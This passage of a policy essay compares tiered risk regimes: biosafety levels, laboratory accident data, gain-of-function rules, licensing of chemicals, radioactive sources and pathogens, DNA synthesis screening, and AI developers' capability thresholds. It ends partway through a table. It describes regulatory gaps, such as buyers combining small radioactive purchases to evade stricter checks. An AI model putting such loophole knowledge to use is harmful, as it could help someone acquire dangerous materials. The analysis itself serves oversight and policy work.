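The Covid-19 virus also fits poorly into the risk groups. The American definition of Risk Group 3 covers agents that pose a high risk to the infected person but a low risk to the community. Covid-19 was closer to the reverse, killing a small share of the people who caught it but spreading to every continent. A risk group combines severity and transmissibility in a single number, but transmissibility matters more for the extreme events that account for most expected deaths. An untreatable disease that hardly spreads can be placed in a higher group than a treatable one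 that could start a pandemic.

### From Asilomar to the 2020 manual

American health officials had already sorted natural pathogens into hazard classes when genetic engineering began, but nobody knew whether moving genes between species could create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They graded experiments from minimal to high risk and recommended stricter containment for each higher grade. They advised against a few experiments because they did not think any laboratory of the time could contain them.

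The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment called P1 to P4. The guidelines also required "biological containment" for some work, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. As research continued without a disaster, NIH moved many experiments to lower levels. A 1984 federal handbook set out the four biosafety levels for work with pathogens generally. In its *Request for Comment* (2026) on new rules, NIH credits the original guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research.

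The Asilomar approach was to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in, which suits a hazard whose tier is still uncertain. But it works only if early experiments can reveal rare dangers as well as common ones.

Over time, many laboratories came to equate risk groups with biosafety levels, so they automatically assigned Risk Group 3 agents to BSL-3 laboratories. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, published in 2020, separated the two. It defines risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm combined with the severity of that harm. A dangerous microbe in a sealed tube is a serious hazard but a small risk, and the risk rises when someone opens the tube or grows more of the microbe.

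The World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual replaces the four fixed levels with core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures for riskier work, and maximum containment for the most dangerous work. Staff gather information about the agent and the procedure, evaluate the risks, plan how to control them, put the measures in place, and later review whether they work. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, laboratories add measures beyond the core only where their risk assessment shows they are needed.

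WHO's main reason was that rigid matching wastes limited resources. A BSL-3 laboratory is expensive to build and run, and a poor country that must use one for every test involving a Risk Group 3 agent will do less testing. Rigid matching can also be too lenient, since it may assign the same level to a small sample and a large vat of the same bacterium.

WHO kept three of its tiers, but now assigns work to them by its risk rather than by the identity of the microbe. This is more accurate if the people assessing the risk are competent, but it is harder to check. An inspector can look up an agent on a list and see whether the air flows inward, but cannot so easily tell whether a risk assessment was sound. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, support risk-based precautions but warn that staff often don't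 know the methods, resist change and differ in how much risk they tolerate. Where judgment is poor, rigid tiers have some value because they limit the damage it can do.

### The accident record

Blacksell and colleagues also collected the best-known recent evidence on how often laboratory precautions fail. They searched PubMed and three biosafety and disease-reporting databases in English, Chinese and German, and found 94 reports of laboratory-acquired infections. The reports covered 51 pathogens and 309 people, eight of whom died.

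Of the 309 infections, 81 percent involved Risk Group 2 agents, 13 percent Risk Group 3 and 1 percent Risk Group 4. Stricter precautions may well be part of the reason for the lower shares in the upper tiers, but far more people also handle *Salmonella* than Ebola virus. Blacksell and colleagues had no figures for the hours worked at each level, so nobody can calculate from their data whether an hour at BSL-3 is safer than an hour at BSL-2.

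Infections with low-tier agents can still be fatal. Three of the seven people who caught *Neisseria meningitidis*, a Risk Group 2 bacterium that causes meningitis, died of it. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 percent of all the infections.

Blacksell and colleagues separately counted 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment. Of these, 12 involved Risk Group 3 agents and 12 reached the world outside the laboratory. Most infected nobody, but in 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria, which infected 10,528 people. The other escapes in their table led to about 20 recorded human infections in total, so the Lanzhou accident accounts for more than 99 percent of the infections.

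The Lanzhou plant made vaccine in bulk, and Blacksell and colleagues suggest that large-scale production helps explain why Risk Group 3 agents dominate the list of escapes. Risk groups don't account for the quantity of a pathogen being handled. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, so the Lanzhou outbreak could not keep growing on its own.

SARS had stopped spreading among people by July 2003, but the virus then escaped from laboratories in three places within nine months. The first escape, in Singapore in August, exposed 84 people and infected one. Investigators traced it to a student whose West Nile virus samples were contaminated with SARS virus. The second, in Taiwan in December, exposed 74 people and infected one, a researcher who had cleaned up a spill in a BSL-4 laboratory. The third, in Beijing in April 2004, exposed 747 people and infected 11, and the mother of one infected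 researcher died. Staff there had handled virus that they wrongly believed was inactivated.

A stricter biosafety level would not have prevented these escapes. Taiwan's laboratory already operated at the highest level, the Singapore student did not know which virus was in the sample, and the Beijing staff thought their virus was dead. A biosafety level protects people only if they follow its instructions and know what they are handling.

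In August 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England, shared by a public institute and a commercial vaccine maker. The virus devastates livestock, and Britain had assigned it to the strictest category for animal diseases. Contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains, and the virus reached nearby farms. High containment depends on pipes and filters that researchers rarely see, and maintaining them requires continued funding.

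The accident record is incomplete. Blacksell and colleagues relied on published and voluntary reports, which probably overrepresent severe incidents. Of the 309 infections they counted, 238 occurred in the United States, probably because of better reporting as well as the number of laboratories there. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

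*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the first review's period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. That is more than double the first review's total, although the period was only about three years longer, so the count seems to depend heavily on how reviewers search and what they include. The later review reports 276 infections in research laboratories and 227 in clinical ones, where staff often do not know which pathogen a patient's sample contains.

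### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

None of these escapes started a pandemic, so anyone who wants to estimate that risk has to multiply the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby did this in 2014 for research on highly transmissible influenza. They started from about 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years at BSL-3, where a laboratory-year means one laboratory working for one year. They then assumed a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would set off widespread transmission:

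0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012

This gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would together have about a 1 to 11 percent chance of starting one, even though a single laboratory might seem tolerably safe at that rate.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who studies how influenza spreads between ferrets, calculated a far lower risk for his own laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, gives Fouchier's estimate as a 1-in-10-million chance of infection per worker per year, or 1 in a million per year for a laboratory with ten workers. The laboratory figure is 2,000 times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Even with their highest figure for onward spread, the chance of a pandemic would be less than 1 in a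 million per laboratory-year.

Both sides drew on accident reports that American laboratories sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010, but they disagreed about how to apply them. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated a laboratory like Fouchier's as a typical BSL-3 facility, whereas Fouchier adjusted for its extra safeguards. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015), he writes that experiments take place inside sealed cabinets, that highly trained staff handle animals in pairs, and that everyone is vaccinated against the virus they study.

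Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, objected to how Fouchier measured exposure. People with access to a laboratory spend very different amounts of time in it, so the number of authorized workers is a poor guide to risk. They preferred records from National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases laboratories, where three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work. That is about a 1 percent chance of infection per 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time year. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three infections, and its 95 percent interval is about 0.2 to 2.8 percent. But Fouchier's figure per worker is about 100,000 times lower than 1 percent. Even if his staff spent only 200 hours a year in the laboratory, the gap would be about 10,000-fold.

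They also pointed out that a clean record can prove little. If the yearly chance of infection is p, the chance of no infections in n laboratory-years is approximately e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when pn equals 3, so a clean record rules out only rates above about 3/n. To show from experience alone that the rate is no higher than about 1 in a million, 3,000 laboratories would have to work for 1,000 years without an infection.

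Fouchier is probably right that his laboratory was safer than average. His precautions address common causes of infection, and he said in his reply to Klotz that Dutch and American inspectors had examined the facility. But the risk is as low as 1 in a million only if the safeguards fail almost independently of one another. A tired team, a mislabelled sample or deferred repairs can make several safeguards fail at once, as when the Beijing staff's mistake about inactivation made the rest of their containment irrelevant.

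Estimates for other facilities have varied just as widely. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of a foot-and-mouth release from a planned laboratory in Kansas at about 70 percent over 50 years, and later lowered it to 0.11 percent. The typical facility also matters more than the best one to a regulator writing rules for many laboratories. I would give the higher estimates more weight for that purpose, though nobody has the data to estimate the risk precisely.

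### Research that could outgrow its level

Fouchier also argued that the objections to his kind of work apply equally to natural pathogens. This is largely true of the chance of an accident, since a glove is as likely to tear whichever virus is being handled, but much less true of the consequences. People may have some immunity to a virus that already circulates, but perhaps none to one that a laboratory has made more transmissible.

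Such research also undermines the normal way of choosing a biosafety level. A laboratory starts from the risk group of the original microbe, but the experiment may produce a more dangerous microbe, and the researchers may find that out only afterwards. Careful laboratories choose the level for the worst result they expect, but their precautions then depend on a forecast. In its request for comment, NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point when scientists modify an agent.

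Governments have therefore added a separate review of whether such experiments should happen at all. In January 2012 Fouchier and other influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for similar work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review for proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the definition covered pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but excluded unmodified natural ones.

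Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued for a stricter test based on the Nuremberg Code. Under it, an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that are large enough to offset the risk and that safer research cannot provide, so good containment alone does not justify the experiment.

In May 2024 the White House combined the earlier rules into one policy with two categories. NIH explains that Category 1 covered "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that others could misuse, and Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Category 1 applied to listed agents, including all of Risk Group 4 and most of Risk Group 3. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it.

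Under the order, agencies also had to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, which broadly means making a biological agent more harmful. Reason (2025) reported in September that officials had missed the order's deadlines for new rules. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026.

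The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of asking for stronger containment. The ban covers projects that seek, or carry a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the revival of an extinct pathogen, and that could also seriously harm society. It also covers the creation of mirror organisms. Research that only might have such an outcome can receive funding after an independent body reviews it and recommends changes that keep it out of the banned category.

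The policy replaces a list of agents with a judgment about consequences, much as WHO did for containment. It can cover microbes that are on no list, but it relies on researchers to first recognize that their own projects are risky, and their funding may depend on the answer. To offset that incentive, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not risky, and researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

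The threshold is also hard to apply. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it is possible but highly unlikely. This is a sensible way to avoid needless reviews for ordinary harms, but a 1-in-10,000 chance that a pathogen kills millions may count as highly unlikely and still mean hundreds of expected deaths.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious-disease research in general. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, includes both comments and adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions are some evidence that officials have restricted lower-tier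 work, though they came before the new definition.

The rules are still in transition in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. NIH is keeping potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects paused until it sets its own requirements.

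NIH is also rewriting its ordinary biosafety rules. Its draft, open for comment until 19 October 2026, would extend them from genetic engineering to all biomedical laboratory research with human biohazards at institutions that receive NIH funding. Oversight would vary more with risk, as a comparison published by NIH (2026) shows. Local committees could approve lower containment for Risk Group 2 agents, but a first request to lower it for Risk Group 3 or 4 agents would still need NIH's approval. Institutions would report every BSL-3 and BSL-4 incident to NIH, including possible exposures, but could handle most minor BSL-2 incidents themselves.

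That directs NIH's attention to the accidents most likely to become catastrophes. The draft also requires institutions to post all incident reports publicly, including minor ones, so officials can still get information about the tier where most known infections occur.

### Misuse and unregistered work

Biosafety levels address accidents in laboratories that follow the rules. Preventing theft and deliberate release is called biosecurity, which WHO covers separately in its *Laboratory biosecurity guidance*. The two overlap, since locks and access lists serve both, but a safety cabinet does not stop an authorized worker from taking a sample. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before any trial. Select-agent rules, which require vetting of people with access to listed pathogens, and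 the screening of DNA orders are meant to prevent deliberate misuse.

Biosafety levels also do not constrain people who keep their work secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties. The select-agent rules are a partial exception, but federal policy otherwise generally does not cover privately funded research. The July 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to report risky work they fund from other sources, but only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt similar oversight. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would require new legislation.

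## Licences and control of dangerous materials

Biosafety levels cover only how a laboratory handles a pathogen, so governments use licences to control who may have one. They also use licences for nerve agents, radioactive sources and many other dangerous materials. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium also come under separate safeguards between states. Licensing intrudes far less than preventive control because regulators monitor thousands of users instead of everyone.

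Under most licensing regimes, a government lists the dangerous materials and sets the quantity at which stricter rules begin. It vets the people and companies that want more than that quantity, and suppliers record each transfer. Inspectors then compare the records with the actual stock. They can only check stock that somebody has declared, so the later steps depend heavily on the list and the threshold.

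### Chemicals, radioactive sources and pathogens

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts radioactive sources into five categories in its *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005). The United States keeps a list of "select agents" (pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health) and classes the most dangerous as Tier 1.

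| Tier | Entry test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | At most 1 tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection; no transfers to countries outside the treaty |
| Chemical Schedule 2 | Significant danger but no large-scale commercial production, such as a precursor of mustard gas | Yearly declarations above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections from ten times those amounts |
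| Chemical Schedule 3 | Dangerous, but industry makes it in bulk, such as phosgene | Yearly declarations above 30 tonnes; inspections above 200 tonnes |
| Radioactive categories 1 and 2 | At least 10 times the "dangerous" amount (1,000 times for category 1) | National register; exporting country gives notice and importing country consents where appropriate |
| Radioactive category 3 | 1 to 10 times the dangerous amount | Countries may add these sources to the register |
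| Radioactive categories 4 and 5 | Less than the dangerous amount | Basic regulatory control |
| Select agents | On the American list | Registration, FBI check of everyone with access, approval before transfers, inspections |
| Select agents, Tier 1 | Greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, such as Ebola virus | Also a suitability assessment before access, continued monitoring of staff and extra physical barriers |

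The chemical schedules take into account a chemical's peaceful uses as well as its danger. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers need huge amounts of it to make plastics. Strict control of phosgene would be very expensive, so the treaty's negotiators accepted weaker control. A tier in such a regime reflects how much a society is willing to spend on control, which may be less than the hazard warrants.

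The negotiators also had armies in mind. A 30-tonne threshold makes sense for detecting a national arsenal, but the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a tiny fraction of that much sarin. Stopping small groups falls largely to national laws and police.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if it is missing from the convention's schedules. The schedules only determine what governments must declare and inspectors can check. The Novichok nerve agents were therefore already illegal as weapons when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but they were not subject to this monitoring because member states did not add them to Schedule 1 until the following year.

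Regulators categorise a radioactive source by dividing its activity, A, by a D value that the IAEA sets for each material. D is the amount of radioactivity that could kill or severely injure people if it were not under control. To keep the categories the same in every country, the IAEA left out the cost of cleaning up after someone scatters the material. The scale is a good guide to the danger of picking up a lost source, but this omission makes it a poor guide to the damage from a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and could make a district unusable while killing few people.

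American officials considered economic harm as well as harm to people when they chose the Tier 1 agents. They included the foot-and-mouth virus, which hardly ever infects people, because an outbreak could ruin livestock farming. Small amounts of a listed toxin are exempt, but the rules for living agents apply to any amount because a single vial of live virus can be grown into a large stock in a few days.

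Tier 1 dates from 2012. Its suitability checks address the danger of misuse by people with authorized access, which locks cannot prevent. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had such access.

### Working caesium-137 through the categories

Hospitals and industry use caesium-137, a radioactive metal, to irradiate blood and to measure things such as the density of a material. Its D value is 0.1 terabecquerels (TBq), where one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The categories follow by multiplication:

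| Activity of caesium-137 | A/D | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TBq or more | 1,000 or more | 1 |
| 1 to 100 TBq | 10 to 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.1 to 1 TBq | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 TBq | 0.01 to 1 | 4 |
| Less than 0.001 TBq, but above the exempt amount | Less than 0.01 | 5 |

A typical blood irradiator contains about 260 TBq, which is 2,600 times the D value and puts it in category 1. The smallest contain about 37 TBq, which by itself would put them in category 2, but the IAEA recommends category 1 for them too. Its experts also considered factors such as a source's physical form, its shielding and the history of accidents, and they acknowledge that this part of the categorization is subjective.

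The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same boundaries. In its *Appendix A to Part 37*, caesium-137 enters category 2 at 1 TBq and category 1 at 100 TBq. The owner's duties increase sharply at 1 TBq. The NRC's security rule, *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013), requires the owner to investigate the background of anyone with unescorted access, keep the material in a security zone, detect intruders without delay and arrange for an armed police response. The owner must also check every week that a category 2 source is still there, and be able to detect immediately any attempt to remove a category 1 source. Anyone who sells either category must first verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or its online system.

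None of this applies to someone who owns only 0.9 TBq, though they still need a licence. Such jumps are unavoidable in a tiered regime because a source just below a boundary is almost as dangerous as one just above it.

The rules do allow for several small sources in one place. Two caesium sources of 0.6 TBq each are in category 3 separately, but together they make 1.2 TBq and fall in category 2. For a mixture, regulators divide the activity of each material by its own threshold and add the results. The category 2 threshold for cobalt-60 is 0.3 TBq, so 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 stored with 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 gives:

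0.5/1 + 0.2/0.3 ≈ 1.17

The total exceeds 1, so the store as a whole is in category 2. Under the American rule, sources count together if breaching one physical barrier would give access to them all. This works well for a hospital that reports its stock honestly, but it does not help a supplier who cannot know what the buyer has obtained elsewhere.

### What the undercover tests found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested American controls on radioactive materials three times. GAO said that in 2007 its investigators obtained a licence and then agreements to buy devices that together held a dangerous quantity of material. Their attempt failed in Maryland, where officials insisted on visiting the applicant's premises, PBS News Hour (2007) reported.

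The NRC reacted quickly by suspending licensing while it tightened its checks, and it stopped presuming that applicants were acting in good faith, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also began to require face-to-face meetings with applicants.

GAO tried three more times to get a licence and succeeded only once, according to results it published in 2016. But White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, acknowledged that the investigators could have used that licence to receive twice the quantity it allowed, enough to require extra security.

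GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the third test, in which investigators bought a category 3 quantity from each of two American suppliers. Another attempted purchase failed. GAO concluded that a malicious buyer might be able to combine category 3 purchases into a category 2 quantity without passing the category 2 checks.

These attempts show that the weakness exists and that it survived two rounds of reform, but there were too few of them to show how often a real criminal would succeed. The regulator had mainly improved its scrutiny of applicants, which seems to have helped, but buyers could still build up their holdings through sales that each looked small.

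All quantity thresholds share a weakness because they apply to each transaction or site, while the harm depends on the total that one person gathers. Unless somebody tracks each buyer's total, a person can gather more than the threshold amount through purchases that are each below it.

Regulators can reduce the problem by lowering the threshold, but small quantities are common, so this brings many more ordinary users under strict rules. They could instead record small sales centrally or require suppliers to check every buyer. American select-agent rules take a version of the last approach for toxins, requiring even suppliers of exempt amounts to document that the recipient has a legitimate need for the toxin.

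GAO recommended a similar check for radioactive sources. It asked the NRC to immediately require suppliers to verify category 3 licences with the regulator, and to make the licences more secure. NRC staff agreed and were already drafting a rule on verification. In March 2024, however, the commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision, so the draft did not pass. GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC had also postponed its work on more secure licences, which it expected to finish in early 2027.

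The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that category 3 radioactive material is unlikely to kill even someone who stays close to it for days or weeks. GAO warns that a category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars in economic and social costs. Both claims can be true, because the categories leave out cleanup costs. If the tiers should reflect economic damage, some category 3 sources are probably in too low a tier.

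The NRC has since proposed loosening the rules for the upper categories, which cover about 80,000 quantities of material in the United States. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (NRC, 2026) would end the weekly checks of category 2 sources and the repeat background investigation of staff every ten years. Owners would retrain security staff and coordinate with local police every three years instead of every year, unless something significant changed. The proposal would not require suppliers to verify category 3 licences. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date of the final rule.

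The NRC argues for dropping the weekly checks because workers use many category 2 sources daily and would soon notice a missing one. This is persuasive for a busy industrial radiography device, but much less so for a source in storage. The NRC argues for ending repeat investigations because none has led an owner to revoke anyone's access since the requirement began in 2013. But malicious insiders are rare, and a clean record is weak evidence about rare events, as Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out about laboratory infections. The prospect of another investigation may also have deterred some people.

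Keeping total quantities small limits the harm that radioactive material can do, but it does not give the same protection against pathogens, because pathogens multiply. A thief with twice as much radioactive material can cause roughly twice as much contamination.

### DNA synthesis as a controlled service

Controls on stored pathogens also depend on a would-be user having to get a sample from someone who has one. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Anyone who can order the right DNA and has the skill to use it may not need a sample, so governments have begun to treat DNA synthesis as something to control.

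Synthesis is a convenient place for a check because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two main safeguards. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and compares the ordered sequence with a database of hazardous ones. Customers may not want to reveal a commercial design, and publishing the database could be dangerous. The SecureDNA system is designed to make the comparison without revealing the order or the database.

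Screening orders is a form of tiered access to a service. Most orders match nothing hazardous and go ahead. When one does match, the supplier asks more about the customer and the purpose, and can refuse the order. This places little burden on ordinary researchers compared with many other precautions in a graduated regime. Many large suppliers began screening before governments asked them to.

The United States has used research funding to encourage screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA. Under a White House framework issued in 2024, scientists with federal life-science funding were due to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The executive order of May 2025 that suspended dangerous gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Funding conditions cover most American academic scientists, but not private buyers without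 federal grants.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that recommends screening both orders and customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for suppliers in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

Screening has gaps, and Chan and colleagues report that suppliers' practices vary considerably. It also works best while a limited number of companies make most synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored firms provide synthesis as a service, which would keep production concentrated but somewhat reduce competition and convenience.

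### How much risk access control can remove

Licensing reduces the number of dangerous people who can act, and a good regime may reduce it by much more than half. It may therefore cut Type 1 risk by more than the 5 or 10 percent that Bostrom estimates would come from halving the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom does not extend his estimate to access control, so the extension below is a reconstruction from his assumptions.

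Let W be the number of people willing and able to use a technology for mass destruction, and n the number of such people needed to devastate civilization. A Type 1 vulnerability exists only if n is no larger than W. Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely to contain n (a log-uniform prior). The range from 1 to W covers D = log₁₀ W powers of ten.

Now suppose that access control divides W by a factor k. Devastation still follows if n is at most W/k. It no longer follows if n lies between W/k and W, a stretch that covers log₁₀ k of the D powers of ten. So:

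share of risk removed ≈ log₁₀(k) / D

For k = 2 and D = 3, the formula gives 0.30/3, or 10 percent. With D = 6, it gives 5 percent. Bostrom's two figures therefore correspond to uncertainty over three and six powers of ten. For k = 100 and D = 6, the result is 2/6, or 33 percent.

| Reduction in dangerous people | D = 3 | D = 3.9 | D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (k = 2) | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 99 percent (k = 100) | 67% | 51% | 33% |
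| 99.9 percent (k = 1,000) | 100% | 77% | 50% |

The middle column matches Bostrom's figure of one willing person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide. D = 6 would require a million willing people, or one in 8,000, which seems high. On Bostrom's figure, a hundredfold reduction would remove only about half the risk, which is still a large benefit from an ordinary kind of regulation.

The result assumes, among other things, that dangerous people lose access at the same rate as everyone else. A person set on mass murder may try harder than an ordinary hobbyist to get a licence or a job in the right laboratory. Suppose a regime excludes 99 percent of the public, but someone in the apocalyptic residual is ten times as likely as others to get through. Then k is 10 rather than 100, and with D = 3.9 the regime removes 26 percent of the risk rather than 51. Good vetting would have the opposite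 effect, because it would exclude dangerous applicants in particular.

The log-uniform prior may also overstate the benefit, since a self-spreading pathogen might need only one attacker. If there is an even chance that one attacker is enough, and the log-uniform prior applies otherwise, the benefit of a hundredfold reduction falls from 51 to 26 percent. The 100 percent in the table is also misleading, because it leaves one person who could still act, and one might be enough.

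However, the formula counts only devastation, so it leaves out lives saved when the damage stays below Bostrom's threshold or exceeds it by less than it otherwise would.

Very restrictive access could do better still. Suppose only 10,000 people in the world can use a technology, and one in a million of them belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The chance that the group contains even one dangerous person is about 1 percent. If the whole group is replaced ten times, the chance that it has ever included one rises to about 10 percent. If dangerous people are also ten times as common among those who seek access, it rises to 63 percent. Vetting therefore matters most in the smallest and most dangerous groups, which supports the suitability checks of Tier 1.

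Bostrom sees a similar opportunity when a technology is new. For the first few years, only specialists in one type of laboratory might be able to use it, and closer screening of applicants could make "a meaningful dent in the risk". He regards this as temporary relief that gives time to prepare other defences. If the number of capable people grows tenfold each decade, for example, 20 years of growth cancels a hundredfold reduction.

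Licences and material controls require something scarce that a government can control. Bostrom's bomb of glass, metal and a battery has no scarce ingredient. Governments could ban new glass and confiscate windows, but he points out that broken pieces would lie around for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries. No modern economy could give up metal. A licence would therefore exclude almost nobody who wanted to build the bomb, so k would be close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0.

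## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Someone who obtains the right DNA still needs the skill to turn it into a weapon. An AI model that supplied that skill would weaken every control that depends on experts being scarce. The largest AI developers have therefore adopted rules for their own models. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company requires safeguards. The company tests new models for the ability, and if a model reaches the threshold, it applies the safeguards before training the model further or releasing it.

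Some safeguards limit what users can get from a model. For instance, AI systems called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the restrictions.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Of the twelve companies' policies METR looked at, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

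### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

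Anthropic has since loosened the scheme several times. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would need.

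The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July. Anthropic still doesn't specify in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. It found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Like WHO's move away from fixed biosafety levels, this change makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers do. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

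Anthropic also changed its commitment to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

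Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to having one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times.

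Anthropic argues that risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a real problem, but the new policy gives weaker assurance when competition is close, which is also when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

### The biological thresholds compared

OpenAI still uses the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a companion document on its new legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

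| Company | Lower biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Recent classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more | Claude Mythos 5.1: lower met, higher not met |
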